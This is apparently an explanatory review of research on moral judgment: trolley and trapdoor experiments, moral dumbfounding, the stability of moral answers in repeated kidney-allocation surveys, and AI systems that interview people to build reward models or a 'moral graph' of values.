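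This is the reverse of what happened with gambles, where Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices far more often than they dropped the rule. It also goes against Rawls's expectation that people will often keep the rule against blaming someone for a trait he could not change. Perhaps people care little which of two gambles they chose, but have strong feelings about a world full of miserable lives. They have also probably never thought about principles of population ethics before, whereas they have lived with the idea that blame requires some control all their lives. People may well give up whichever side they hold less firmly, in which case the results depend as much on the topic chosen as on how people reason.

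Considering a single case can weaken people's belief in a moral principle, even when nobody asks them to choose between the two. In a 2015 study, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel asked people about a utilitarian principle, which favours whatever action does the most good, and most strongly endorsed it. The participants then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks doing the most good would be wrong. A standard dilemma of this kind involves a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Afterwards, participants agreed with the principle less, and the change lasted at least several hours.

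The participants had not necessarily resolved the conflict. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" still accepts a principle after rejecting what it implies in a particular case. She also may not have changed her mind about what matters. She may have taken "do the most good" to cover ordinary acts of kindness and noticed only later that it also covers the surgeon.

Some apparent conflicts involve principles that the participants never held. In *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, Luptáková (2025) gave a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom dilemmas about rationing health care. Policy makers most commonly apply principles that favor the more severely ill of two equal-sized groups but allow a very large number of minor complaints to outweigh one grave illness. Among the respondents, 44% did not always favor the more severely ill group when the groups were equal.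 Most of the others did, but denied that any number of minor complaints could outweigh a grave illness. Luptáková calls this "case–principle inconsistency" and suggests that some of the departures may be justified. Policy makers have reason to care about these departures, but the respondents did not contradict principles of their own. The same is true of the participants in Bonn who rejected an axiom and then violated it.

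### Trolleys, footbridges and trapdoors

The best-known conflict between moral judgments comes from the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. A runaway train is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say they would. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge into the train's path, so that his body slows it down. Most people say they would not, although acting would kill one person and save five in both versions.

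Someone who only counts lives will both divert the train and push the man, and someone who thinks it always wrong to cause a death will do neither. Someone who diverts the train but refuses to push the man needs a finer distinction. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which permits causing a death as a side effect of saving others but forbids using a death as the means of saving them.

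*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) examined what happens to this distinction when people face both versions at once. Physical contact also affects people's judgments, so the researchers replaced the push with a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man. They also changed the side-track case so that diverting the train would save three people instead of five. They recruited 300 people online. One group considered only the side track, another only the trapdoor, and a third both emergencies at the same moment, with time to flip at most one switch.

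When people considered one emergency, 75.5% would divert the train and 41% would drop the man. With both at once, only 18.1% would divert the train, while 45% would drop the man and 37.2% would do nothing.

The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% looks like a mass conversion, but the choice itself had changed. Someone willing to flip either switch will now flip the one that saves five people instead of three. Suppose that everyone who would drop the man would also divert the train. If seeing the two emergencies together changed nobody's mind, the results should then look like the middle column below:

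| Choice | Expected if nobody changed their mind | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the train, saving three | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

About half of the people who would have diverted the train but not dropped the man seem to have abandoned that position, and most of them chose to do nothing. The second experiment showed the same pattern: 23% chose to divert the train when asked what they *would* do, against an expected 46%, and about 19% when asked what they *should* do, against an expected 35%.

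The researchers then told participants in the second experiment to assume that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had wanted to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the train. If they had objected mainly to using a person as a means, more of them should have chosen to divert the train. In a third experiment, 330 people rated how moral each action was. People who saw one case at a time rated diverting the train 6.0 out of 10 and dropping the man 5.0. People who compared the two directly slightly favoured dropping the man, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

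Because each group consisted of different people, no participant had an earlier judgment to give up. Rebekah Sager and her colleagues help fill this gap in *Moral preference reversals*. Across six studies with 719 people, they found that people judged directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few when they considered the acts separately, but as better when they considered them together. The reversal also appeared when the same people judged the acts both ways. One person can therefore hold both rankings and report one or the other depending on how the questions are presented.

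Barak-Corren and colleagues think that seeing the cases together makes people look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easier to put into words than double effect. In an earlier study by Fiery Cushman and others, most people could not explain why they judged the two versions differently, and only a few clearly appealed to the distinction between means and side effects. But people who saw the cases together may also have found double effect unconvincing, or done nothing because the decision was too hard.

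If the researchers are right, people made their judgments consistent by giving up a distinction that they could not name. Something similar happened to the women who wrote down reasons for liking posters and came to favour the ones whose good points were easy to describe. When their judgments about several cases appear to conflict, some philosophers instead assume that some principle accounts for all of them, and they keep looking for it. A questioner could help by describing double effect and asking whether that is what the person had in mind, though an attractive theory might also persuade someone that she had believed it all along.

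### Which case comes first

When people judge the cases one after the other, the order affects their judgments. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people were less willing to divert the train if they had already considered pushing the man. A likely explanation is that they refuse to push, conclude that it is wrong to cause a death, and then apply that conclusion to diverting the train.

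On this account, the wish to be consistent causes the order effect. A person who didn't care about consistency could say no to the push and yes to the side track in either order. Someone who does care carries her first verdict over to the next case, so her answers depend on which case came first. She may then truthfully say that her answers agree and that she stands by them, but this doesn't show that she would have stood by them if the side track had come first.

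In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers as much as other academics. They gave both groups trolley cases in different orders, along with a problem about a disease that described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. The effects were no smaller when the researchers made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case or other ways to describe it. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on the subject or that they already had a stable opinion.

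This is strong evidence that thinking alone does not remove the influence of order. It is weaker evidence about the effect of showing people their conflicts, because nobody told the philosophers that colleagues who saw the cases in another order had answered differently. *Fallible but improvable* suggests that what people look at matters more than how hard they are told to think, because putting the cases side by side helped while an added question about consistency made little difference.

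Researchers disagree about how strong the wider evidence is. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes order effects as well established in moral psychology and tests for them in legal decisions, where they would be a particular problem because courts are supposed to follow precedent. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments on order, disgust and other influences that should not matter, describes the evidence as weak because of problems with the methods. Still, several separate studies have found that the pushing case affects judgments of the diverting case.

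A person can judge two cases for the first time in only one order, so a better test would show the cases to different groups in different orders, and then let everyone see all the cases together and judge them again. If the groups gave the same answers afterward, reflection would have removed the effect of order. If each group became consistent but kept its own verdict, the consistent view it reached would depend partly on which case the experimenter showed first.

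### Judgments that people keep without a reason

People sometimes keep a moral judgment they cannot defend. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong, but the usual reasons don't apply, because the story has no victim and no bad consequences. Psychologists speak of moral dumbfounding when people keep such a judgment although they admit they have no reason for it, or can say only that "it's just wrong". Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgments come from intuition and that people usually find their reasons afterwards.

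McHugh, McGann and colleagues review the objections in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson points out that Julie and Mark took a serious risk, whatever the outcome, and suspects that participants who seem dumbfounded have just given up arguing with an experimenter. Kurt Gray and his colleagues found that people see harm even in stories that researchers wrote to be harmless. A participant who doesn't believe that Julie and Mark will be fine has an ordinary reason to condemn them.

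Edward Royzman and two colleagues tried to count how many people really had no reason for condemning the act. They asked 53 participants whether they could believe that nothing bad would follow from it, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only if it harms someone. They excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought such norm-breaking wrong in itself, since these people had a reason. Four participants remained who condemned the act even though they believed that it harmed nobody and that harmless acts of this kind are acceptable.

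The researchers interviewed these four people individually, pointed out the contradictions in their answers and invited them to revise. Two withdrew their judgment of Julie and Mark, one changed her mind about norms, and one kept all his answers. Royzman and his colleagues concluded that dumbfounding is extremely rare and perhaps does not exist. McHugh and colleagues reply that the interviews pressured people to look consistent, which could have made dumbfounded people stop reporting their dumbfounding. Four people are too few to show how well such interviews usually work, and it is unclear whether the three who changed their answers were persuaded or embarrassed.

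McHugh and colleagues also object that someone who ticks a reason on a list may never have used it. In their first study, participants explained their judgment in their own words, and the researchers ruled out dumbfounding only for those who both mentioned a reason and later endorsed it. Many people still counted as dumbfounded, and the researchers concluded that the phenomenon is real. Their second study also checked whether people applied the idea of harm consistently in other situations. Few participants mentioned harm, endorsed it and applied it consistently, and the researchers again found dumbfounding.

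This standard may be too strict. People who judge the side-track and footbridge cases differently often cannot say why, yet a distinction between means and side effects may still guide them. If a reason counts only when people can state it, anyone who struggles to explain a judgment will be treated as having no reason for it. It is just as easy to be too lenient. Accepting "it breaks a moral norm" as a reason for calling something wrong comes close to letting people repeat the judgment.

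Lacking a reason for a judgment is different from having a conflict. A woman who condemns Julie and Mark but cannot say why has not contradicted herself if she has never claimed that only harmful acts are wrong. If she keeps her judgment after a long discussion, it is reflectively consistent. Critics who call it a prejudice need an argument against the judgment itself.

### Thinking about reasons or about intuitions

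In a paper on moral dilemmas, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski compared different ways of asking people to reflect. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes their three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers, while others had to rely on their spontaneous reactions.

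Each participant judged 48 dilemmas, which varied in whether the benefits of an action outweighed its harms and whether a moral norm forbade the action or called for it. A person who approves of an action only when its benefits are greater is responding to consequences. A person who rejects what a norm forbids and approves of what it requires, whatever the results, is responding to norms. Others tend to favour acting, or not acting, in every dilemma. Varying the dilemmas let the researchers estimate these three tendencies separately.

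In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons responded more to norms than people who relied on intuition. Time spent thinking did not explain the difference. In the third experiment, another group thought about their intuitions before judging, and they did not respond more to norms. Thinking about reasons made people more responsive to consequences only in the second experiment. It made them readier to act in the first experiment, less ready in the second, and neither more nor less ready in the third.

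These results don't fit well with a popular theory that respect for moral rules comes from quick emotional reactions, while careful thought leads people to weigh good and bad consequences. They also contrast with the trolley experiments, in which people who had to choose between two harmful acts mostly chose the one that saved more lives. Reflection doesn't seem to lead people consistently to one kind of judgment, and small changes in the instructions can change the judgment they reach.

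The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so the rules may have come to mind first. Critics of this scoring method add that participants often disagree with the researchers about which outcome is worse or what a norm requires. Someone who scores low on consequences might care about them a great deal but predict different ones than the researchers do. A questioner who tells one person to "think about your reasons" and another to "think about your first reaction" should still expect the instruction to cause some of the difference between their answers.

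### Noticing other people's inconsistencies

People may be bad at noticing when their own judgments conflict. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. In the first experiment, the same was true of non-moral judgments.

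The second experiment tested three explanations for the difference. One was that people protect their own views, so the researchers made participants answerable for their judgments, which is supposed to reduce this bias. Doing so had no effect. Another was that people put more effort into checking other people's answers than their own. Participants did spend more time on other people's answers, but this accounted for only a fraction of the difference.

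The remaining explanation is that people know less about other people's reasons than about their own. Someone may have a good reason for treating two cases differently, and an outsider who can't see that reason may report an inconsistency that isn't there. The researchers found no support for this explanation, but their test was indirect. They took low confidence as a sign that participants had little insight into the other person's reasoning, and participants can be confident even when they misunderstand that reasoning.

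According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the finding gives people a reason to ask others to scrutinise their moral views, even when they only want their own beliefs to be consistent. That seems right, provided that they get to respond. The father who stays late at the office would quickly notice if a colleague said that family came first but was still at his desk at nine. The colleague could notice the same conflict in the father, but might not know that the father's children have swimming practice on Tuesdays. A questioner who points out a conflict should therefore ask whether the cases differ before asking which answer the person wants to change.

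## Surveys that ask the same moral question again

Some of the people who change their answers after researchers point out a conflict would have changed them anyway. To find out how many, other researchers have asked people the same moral question again days later without mentioning their earlier answers. These surveys measure how much answers change without prompting, which is the baseline for any experiment that tries to change them. They do not test whether a judgment survives examination.

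### Six dilemmas, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, including the footbridge and surgeon cases. In another, a bystander could divert poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise.

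On average, 49% of participants gave a dilemma a different rating the second time. About half of these changes were only in degree, but 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas leak. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points, and 54% of participants reversed themselves on at least one of the six dilemmas. That figure would have been about 59% if everyone had been equally likely to reverse, so the reversals came from many people rather than a few.

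Participants might have thought the dilemmas over during the week and changed their minds for a reason. If so, their new answers should have lasted. The researchers therefore asked a third time, and 241 people took part. The odds of a reversal in the third round were about five times as high for people who had already reversed that judgment between the first two. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People often explain their own judgments badly, so the self-reports are weak evidence, but the pattern over three rounds does not depend on them.

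*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemmas about killing with two questionnaires about morality and found that answers to all three were about equally stable.

### The same kidney patients, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people signed up for ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers analysed answers from the 52 who completed at least half of the questions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

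The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her usual answer to it. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 has a response stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, since the usual answer is whichever she gives more often.

For three easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6%. For three hard pairs, which divided the participants, it was between 85.8% and 87.9%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

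Participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks do not explain the changes. Haste does not explain them either, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one hard pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on unusual answers and 9.1 seconds on usual ones. The number of features that differed is not the whole explanation, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five, like those in the hard pairs.

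The best predictor of whether a participant changed her answer was how close the two patients were by her own standards. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, and used those weights to score each patient. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. Many of the changes may therefore have come from people who were nearly indifferent between the patients. The choice would still matter to the patients, and Boerstler and colleagues warn against using surveys that never check whether answers change to set policy on such grave matters.

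### How a fixed lean looks like a change of mind

Suppose that a woman leans towards one of two kidney patients. Every time she sees the pair, she picks him with probability 0.8 and the other patient with probability 0.2, and her values never change. Her answers on two occasions disagree if she picks him and then the other patient, or the other patient and then him. The probability of this is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

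She therefore gives different answers 32% of the time when asked twice, although nothing about her has changed. A researcher who asks 1,000 people like her the same question twice will see about 320 change their answers. The result would be the same if everyone had firm views and 320 people had permanently changed theirs.

Response stability is also easy to mistake for the rate at which repeated answers match. In this calculation, the woman's stability is 80%, but two of her answers to the same question match only 68% of the time. On the hard kidney pairs, average stability was about 86%, but the published averages and the spread between participants imply that roughly a fifth of repeated answers disagreed.

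A third answer helps to tell the two explanations apart. Among people with the woman's lean whose first two answers differ, half will return to their first answer the third time, while people who have changed their minds for good will not. For people with this lean, the odds of changing answers the third time are also about three times as high if their first two answers differed as if they matched. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found this kind of pattern, so most of their participants' reversals were probably not lasting changes of view.

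Fixed leans can also make people seem to resolve conflicts between their answers. Suppose the woman judges two morally alike cases, with the same 80:20 lean on each. Her two answers will conflict 32% of the time. If a researcher picks out those conflicts and asks again, 68% of them will disappear without any reflection. A high share of resolved conflicts proves little unless the total number of conflicts also falls. The total fell in *Fallible but improvable*, but not in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment with Allais's gambles.

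People who rate chatbots disagree with themselves about as often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect the same figure if, on every pair, each person had an 80% chance of choosing one answer and a 20% chance of choosing the other, though a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the typical annotator routinely gave inconsistent ratings, and that the inconsistency did not come from a few careless annotators.

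Agreement was lower when the first preference had been slight, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs in which the rater had called one answer "much better". This gives cleaner data but discards the close calls, which, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

### Stable answers and stable models

*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the kidney experiment with more people and looked for changes in how they decided. It covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The patients now differed in eight features, including past violent crimes and how much they used to drink. Six pairs again appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer an average of 6% to 20% of the time.

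These figures make undecided people look steadier than they are. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 66% response stability over six presentations, because whichever patient came up more often would count as her usual answer.

The researchers also measured model stability, which shows whether a person seems to weigh the features in the same way in different sessions. They fitted a statistical model to her 60 answers from each session and had the models from two sessions predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs. Some of the predictions will match by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

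model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The score is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that agree only as often as expected by chance.

Model stability was lower when more time had passed between the sessions. The correlation was small, at −0.12, and the paper's text mistakenly describes it as positive. It is still some of the better evidence for real change, because a participant whose underlying leaning stayed fixed would contradict their earlier answers as often after two days as after eight.

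Low agreement between models of the same person is weaker evidence of change when the disagreement does not grow with time. In the earlier kidney study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for models of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules perfectly. Boerstler and colleagues took the gap as evidence that the way people decide changes between sessions. But models of a real person with fixed values and some noise in close calls would also agree less often than those of the imaginary participant. A fairer comparison would use a simulated participant with fixed values whose answers were as noisy as a real person's.

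To look for different kinds of change, the researchers behind *Moral Change or Noise?* divided participants at the median on both measures:

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features and then narrowed them down |
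| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

"Unstable" here means only less stable than the median participant, so a division like this would produce unstable groups in any population.

The narrowing in the first two groups was modest. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is zero when a person's choices depend on one feature and highest when all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19. People in these groups who completed all five sessions also tended to say that more features mattered to them than their choices reflected.

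In the group with unstable answers and models, the running total of squared changes in weights rose steeply from session to session. Part of this trend is built into the measure, because such a total can never fall. Noisy answers would also make the estimated weights vary from session to session. People in this group answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which may mean they deliberated less.

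As in the earlier study, answers were less stable when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own standards. They were also less stable among people who used more features and, to a modest degree, among people who took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise. They are right that it is predictable, but a person with fixed values would also waver most on close choices.

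### Which session an AI should follow

The researchers then trained AI models to predict each participant's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. With GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

Part of this error is unavoidable. Even a model that captured the woman's 80:20 lean exactly would mispredict a fifth of her choices, so a high error rate does not show that a model misrepresents her values. A rising error rate is stronger evidence of that. For the people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session became less accurate as they answered more questions. The trend for models trained on the second session fell just short of statistical significance.

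If a person's answers shift, the researchers ask whether an AI should follow the earlier ones, the later ones, some combination or neither. This is hard to answer because, for example, the people who came to rely on fewer features could have made the same choices whether they got tired and took a shortcut or worked out what mattered to them. If they took a shortcut, the first session reflects their values better. If they worked out what mattered, the last session does.

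People who use many features and keep changing their answers are also hard to interpret, because they may not have formed a view yet or may prefer to weigh each case on its own. The researchers would give the first group more cases and wait. For the second group, the AI could follow their current preferences and show them where their answers disagree.

More sessions could show whether a change lasted, but not whether reflection or fatigue caused it, and whether an AI should respect the change depends on the cause. The researchers therefore call for data on people's choices and also their reasons, which could be collected through written explanations or dialogue. They asked participants who finished all five sessions how they had decided, but not why they had changed their answers. However, people may guess at their reasons, and the study of posters found that giving reasons can itself change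 a preference.

Someone who adapts questions to earlier answers has a further reason to find out what kind of inconsistency those answers contain. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared programs that chose each question to be as informative as possible with one that asked questions at random. The participants were simulated, so their true preferences were known.

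When answers wavered mainly in close calls, the better of the adaptive programs still learned faster than random questioning. When the weights behind the answers varied from question to question, adaptive questioning helped only if the variation was small. When values changed drastically in a setting with many features, adaptive questioning did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it relied on answers from before the change.

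These surveys also lost many of their participants. *Moral Change or Noise?* analyzes 404 of its 1,410 participants, and only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions. People who keep coming back and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't, so true instability may be higher than measured. Laypeople judging imaginary patients online have nothing at stake, though, and might answer more consistently if the patients were real. Those who completed all five sessions did so in about eight days, which is too short a time for illness, parenthood or age to change their values.

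### Values over years

The values people report are fairly stable over longer periods. *The Endurance of Politicians’ Values Over Four Decades* (2018) followed members of the British House of Commons who ranked a list of political values in 1971–73 and again about 40 years later. Their rankings showed "remarkable stability", which fits the idea that politicians settle on their values by their early thirties.

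Younger people's values are somewhat less settled. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people three times over eight years, starting when they were between 20 and 28. The average correlation between people's earlier and later answers on ten basic values was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

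Such correlations measure whether people keep the same rank relative to one another, so they can be high even if everyone changes. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, participants became less materialistic and less self-interested on average over three years, but their ranks were nearly as stable as personality traits.

Stable values in a survey also say little about particular decisions, as the father who stays late at the office shows.

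In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) use people's third answers to look for lasting change in the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about their attitudes and habits. They compare two models of how a person answers the same question over the years. In the first, she adjusts her last answer in the light of new experience, so changes tend to last. In the second, she has a settled tendency, and passing influences move her away from it temporarily. Kiley and Vaisey found that most of the change in the survey was short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviour such as going to church.

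*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) tested the two models again with a different statistical method. It used 183 questions that three groups of people had answered three times, about two years apart, which gave 536 sets of answers. The settled-tendency model fitted 71% of the sets better, the lasting-change model fitted 16% better, and the rest were inconclusive. Gun ownership was one of only three questions for which all three groups showed lasting change. This result is reassuring about the method, because people who buy a gun usually keep it.

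A person with a settled tendency can still change her answer often, as the woman with the 80:20 lean does. The method also does not show how many people have changed permanently, and a few may have done so even on questions where settled tendencies fit best.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running surveys, found that people change in lasting ways, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement about such change to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much.

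Poor measurement can also make stable values look unstable. The political scientist Kevin Smith and his colleagues studied how much weight Australian twins gave to moral foundations such as harm, fairness and loyalty. They found little evidence that these weights were stable over time, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*. But according to a reply on the website for Jonathan Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, the first survey used a very short improvised questionnaire, so poor that the study could show nothing about stability.

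In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), Smith's team responded with three more surveys from two countries and reported that problems with the questionnaire did not explain their earlier result. Political attitudes were stable over time in all three. The surveys also gave some evidence that people's politics predicted their later moral foundations better than the reverse.

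## AI systems that interview people about their values

Asking someone the same question twice shows whether their answer changes, but finding out why usually takes a conversation. Language models can now hold such conversations with thousands of people at once, which removes one practical obstacle to repeated questioning about values. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that the models could support a version of wide reflective equilibrium, since they can compare principles, generate counterexamples and point out conflicting judgments. He also warns that the models may write a polished reconciliation where a real disagreement remains.

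### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that questions one person about one value, then uses the transcript to judge new cases on that person's behalf. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo decided what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple computer game. Four characters each own an orchard in one corner of a small grid scattered with apples and garbage. Participants watched the blue character, which earns points for picking apples but not for clearing garbage, and judged whether it was treating the others with respect.

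The conversation has five steps:

1. The program sorts recorded games into groups of similar ones and shows the participant a typical game from each group.
2. She says whether the blue character was respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features of the game she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. She says whether each of them matters to her.
4. If this changes her view, she goes back to the games and judges them again.
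5. Once her view has settled, the language model predicts her verdict on new games, asks her about the one it is least sure of, and adds her answer to the transcript.

The program measures how unsure it is by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two possible verdicts:

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

A game with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the program would ask about the second. In principle it keeps asking until no game's uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, but to save time the researchers limited each of the two loops to one pass.

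The finished transcript serves as the participant's personal reward model, a program that scores behaviour as she would. A language model reads the whole conversation and a description of a new game, then gives the verdict to which it assigns the higher probability. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, so a current model might well do better.

After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 games, and the researchers tested the reward model on 20 of them. They compared it with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on participants' labels. A second study repeated the test with nine people, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

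| Share of verdicts predicted correctly | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| With the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful games, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points in the second (4 to 27).

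The dialogue needed only four to six examples from each person, but it took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed participants worked, labelling 30 cases would have taken seven or eight minutes. For the car dilemmas, a simple network trained on those labels would have predicted people's judgments better in less than half the time, though it had the advantage of a ready-made numerical summary of each dilemma. The dialogue was worth the extra time only for respect, where people's standards were harder to learn from their labels.

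Participants differed greatly in what they meant by respect. They used 12 features between them, such as whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair used the same set. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. Blair and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different interpretations of the value, not noise. Some of it may still be noise, since people often contradict their own earlier answers, as they did in the kidney surveys. A network trained on a single participant's labels reached only 59%, which could be because the labels were noisy or the rules were complicated.

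### Why the dialogue helped

Blair and colleagues attribute the gain to reflection, which they think helps people turn vague values into definite preferences. A simpler possible explanation is that the transcript gives the model more information. If a participant says that trespassing matters to her but garbage doesn't, the model can use that even if she learned nothing about herself. A fairer comparison would be with an equally long conversation that asked for more detail without suggesting anything.

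The timing of the labels raises a more serious problem. Participants labelled the games after the dialogue, and the study used those labels to score both reward models. Suppose a participant starts out thinking only about trespassing. The language model asks whether clearing garbage might also show respect, she decides that it does, and she labels the games accordingly. The transcript contains her new view, so a reward model based on it will predict her labels better than one based on her original explanations. That model would score just as well if the language model had talked her into an opinion she would drop a few days later.

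In interviews afterwards, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant, and Blair and colleagues write that its guesses and alternatives "actively shaped" people's definitions. Seven of the 21 went back through the loop meant for people whose view had changed. The second study offers some evidence that the dialogue can improve accuracy without changing people's views, since accuracy still improved when only one of the nine participants went back, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

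### The moral graph

Blair and colleagues kept each person's values separate. An earlier paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), used a chatbot to collect values from 500 Americans and combine them into one structure, called a moral graph.

Some AI systems that interview people about their values use a definition borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters to her beyond getting the choice right. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it has to do with the kind of friendship she wants.

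Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters carried on January 6. Many participants began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot interviewing them, which ran on GPT-4, then asked what good the rule was meant to protect, or about a time when they had lived by it, or about someone they admired who did. These questions were meant to find out what the person had paid attention to.

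GPT-4 used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The cards are much more specific than the usual value names. For "honesty", one card could be about matching one's claims to the evidence, and another about saying what feels true even when it is hard. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

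### How participants judged one value wiser

A list of cards does not show which value should take priority when two values call for different replies. Klingefjord and colleagues asked which values were wiser rather than which were most popular, because the most popular value may belong to people who know little about the situation. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B against something else that matters.

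Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 wrote stories to help them. It grouped cards that might be better and worse versions of each other, identified what a pair had in common and what the second card made clearer, and described a fictional person moving from the first to the second. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second.

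The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks higher when more arrows lead to it and when those arrows come from highly ranked values. So if one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the support for A also raises D's rank.

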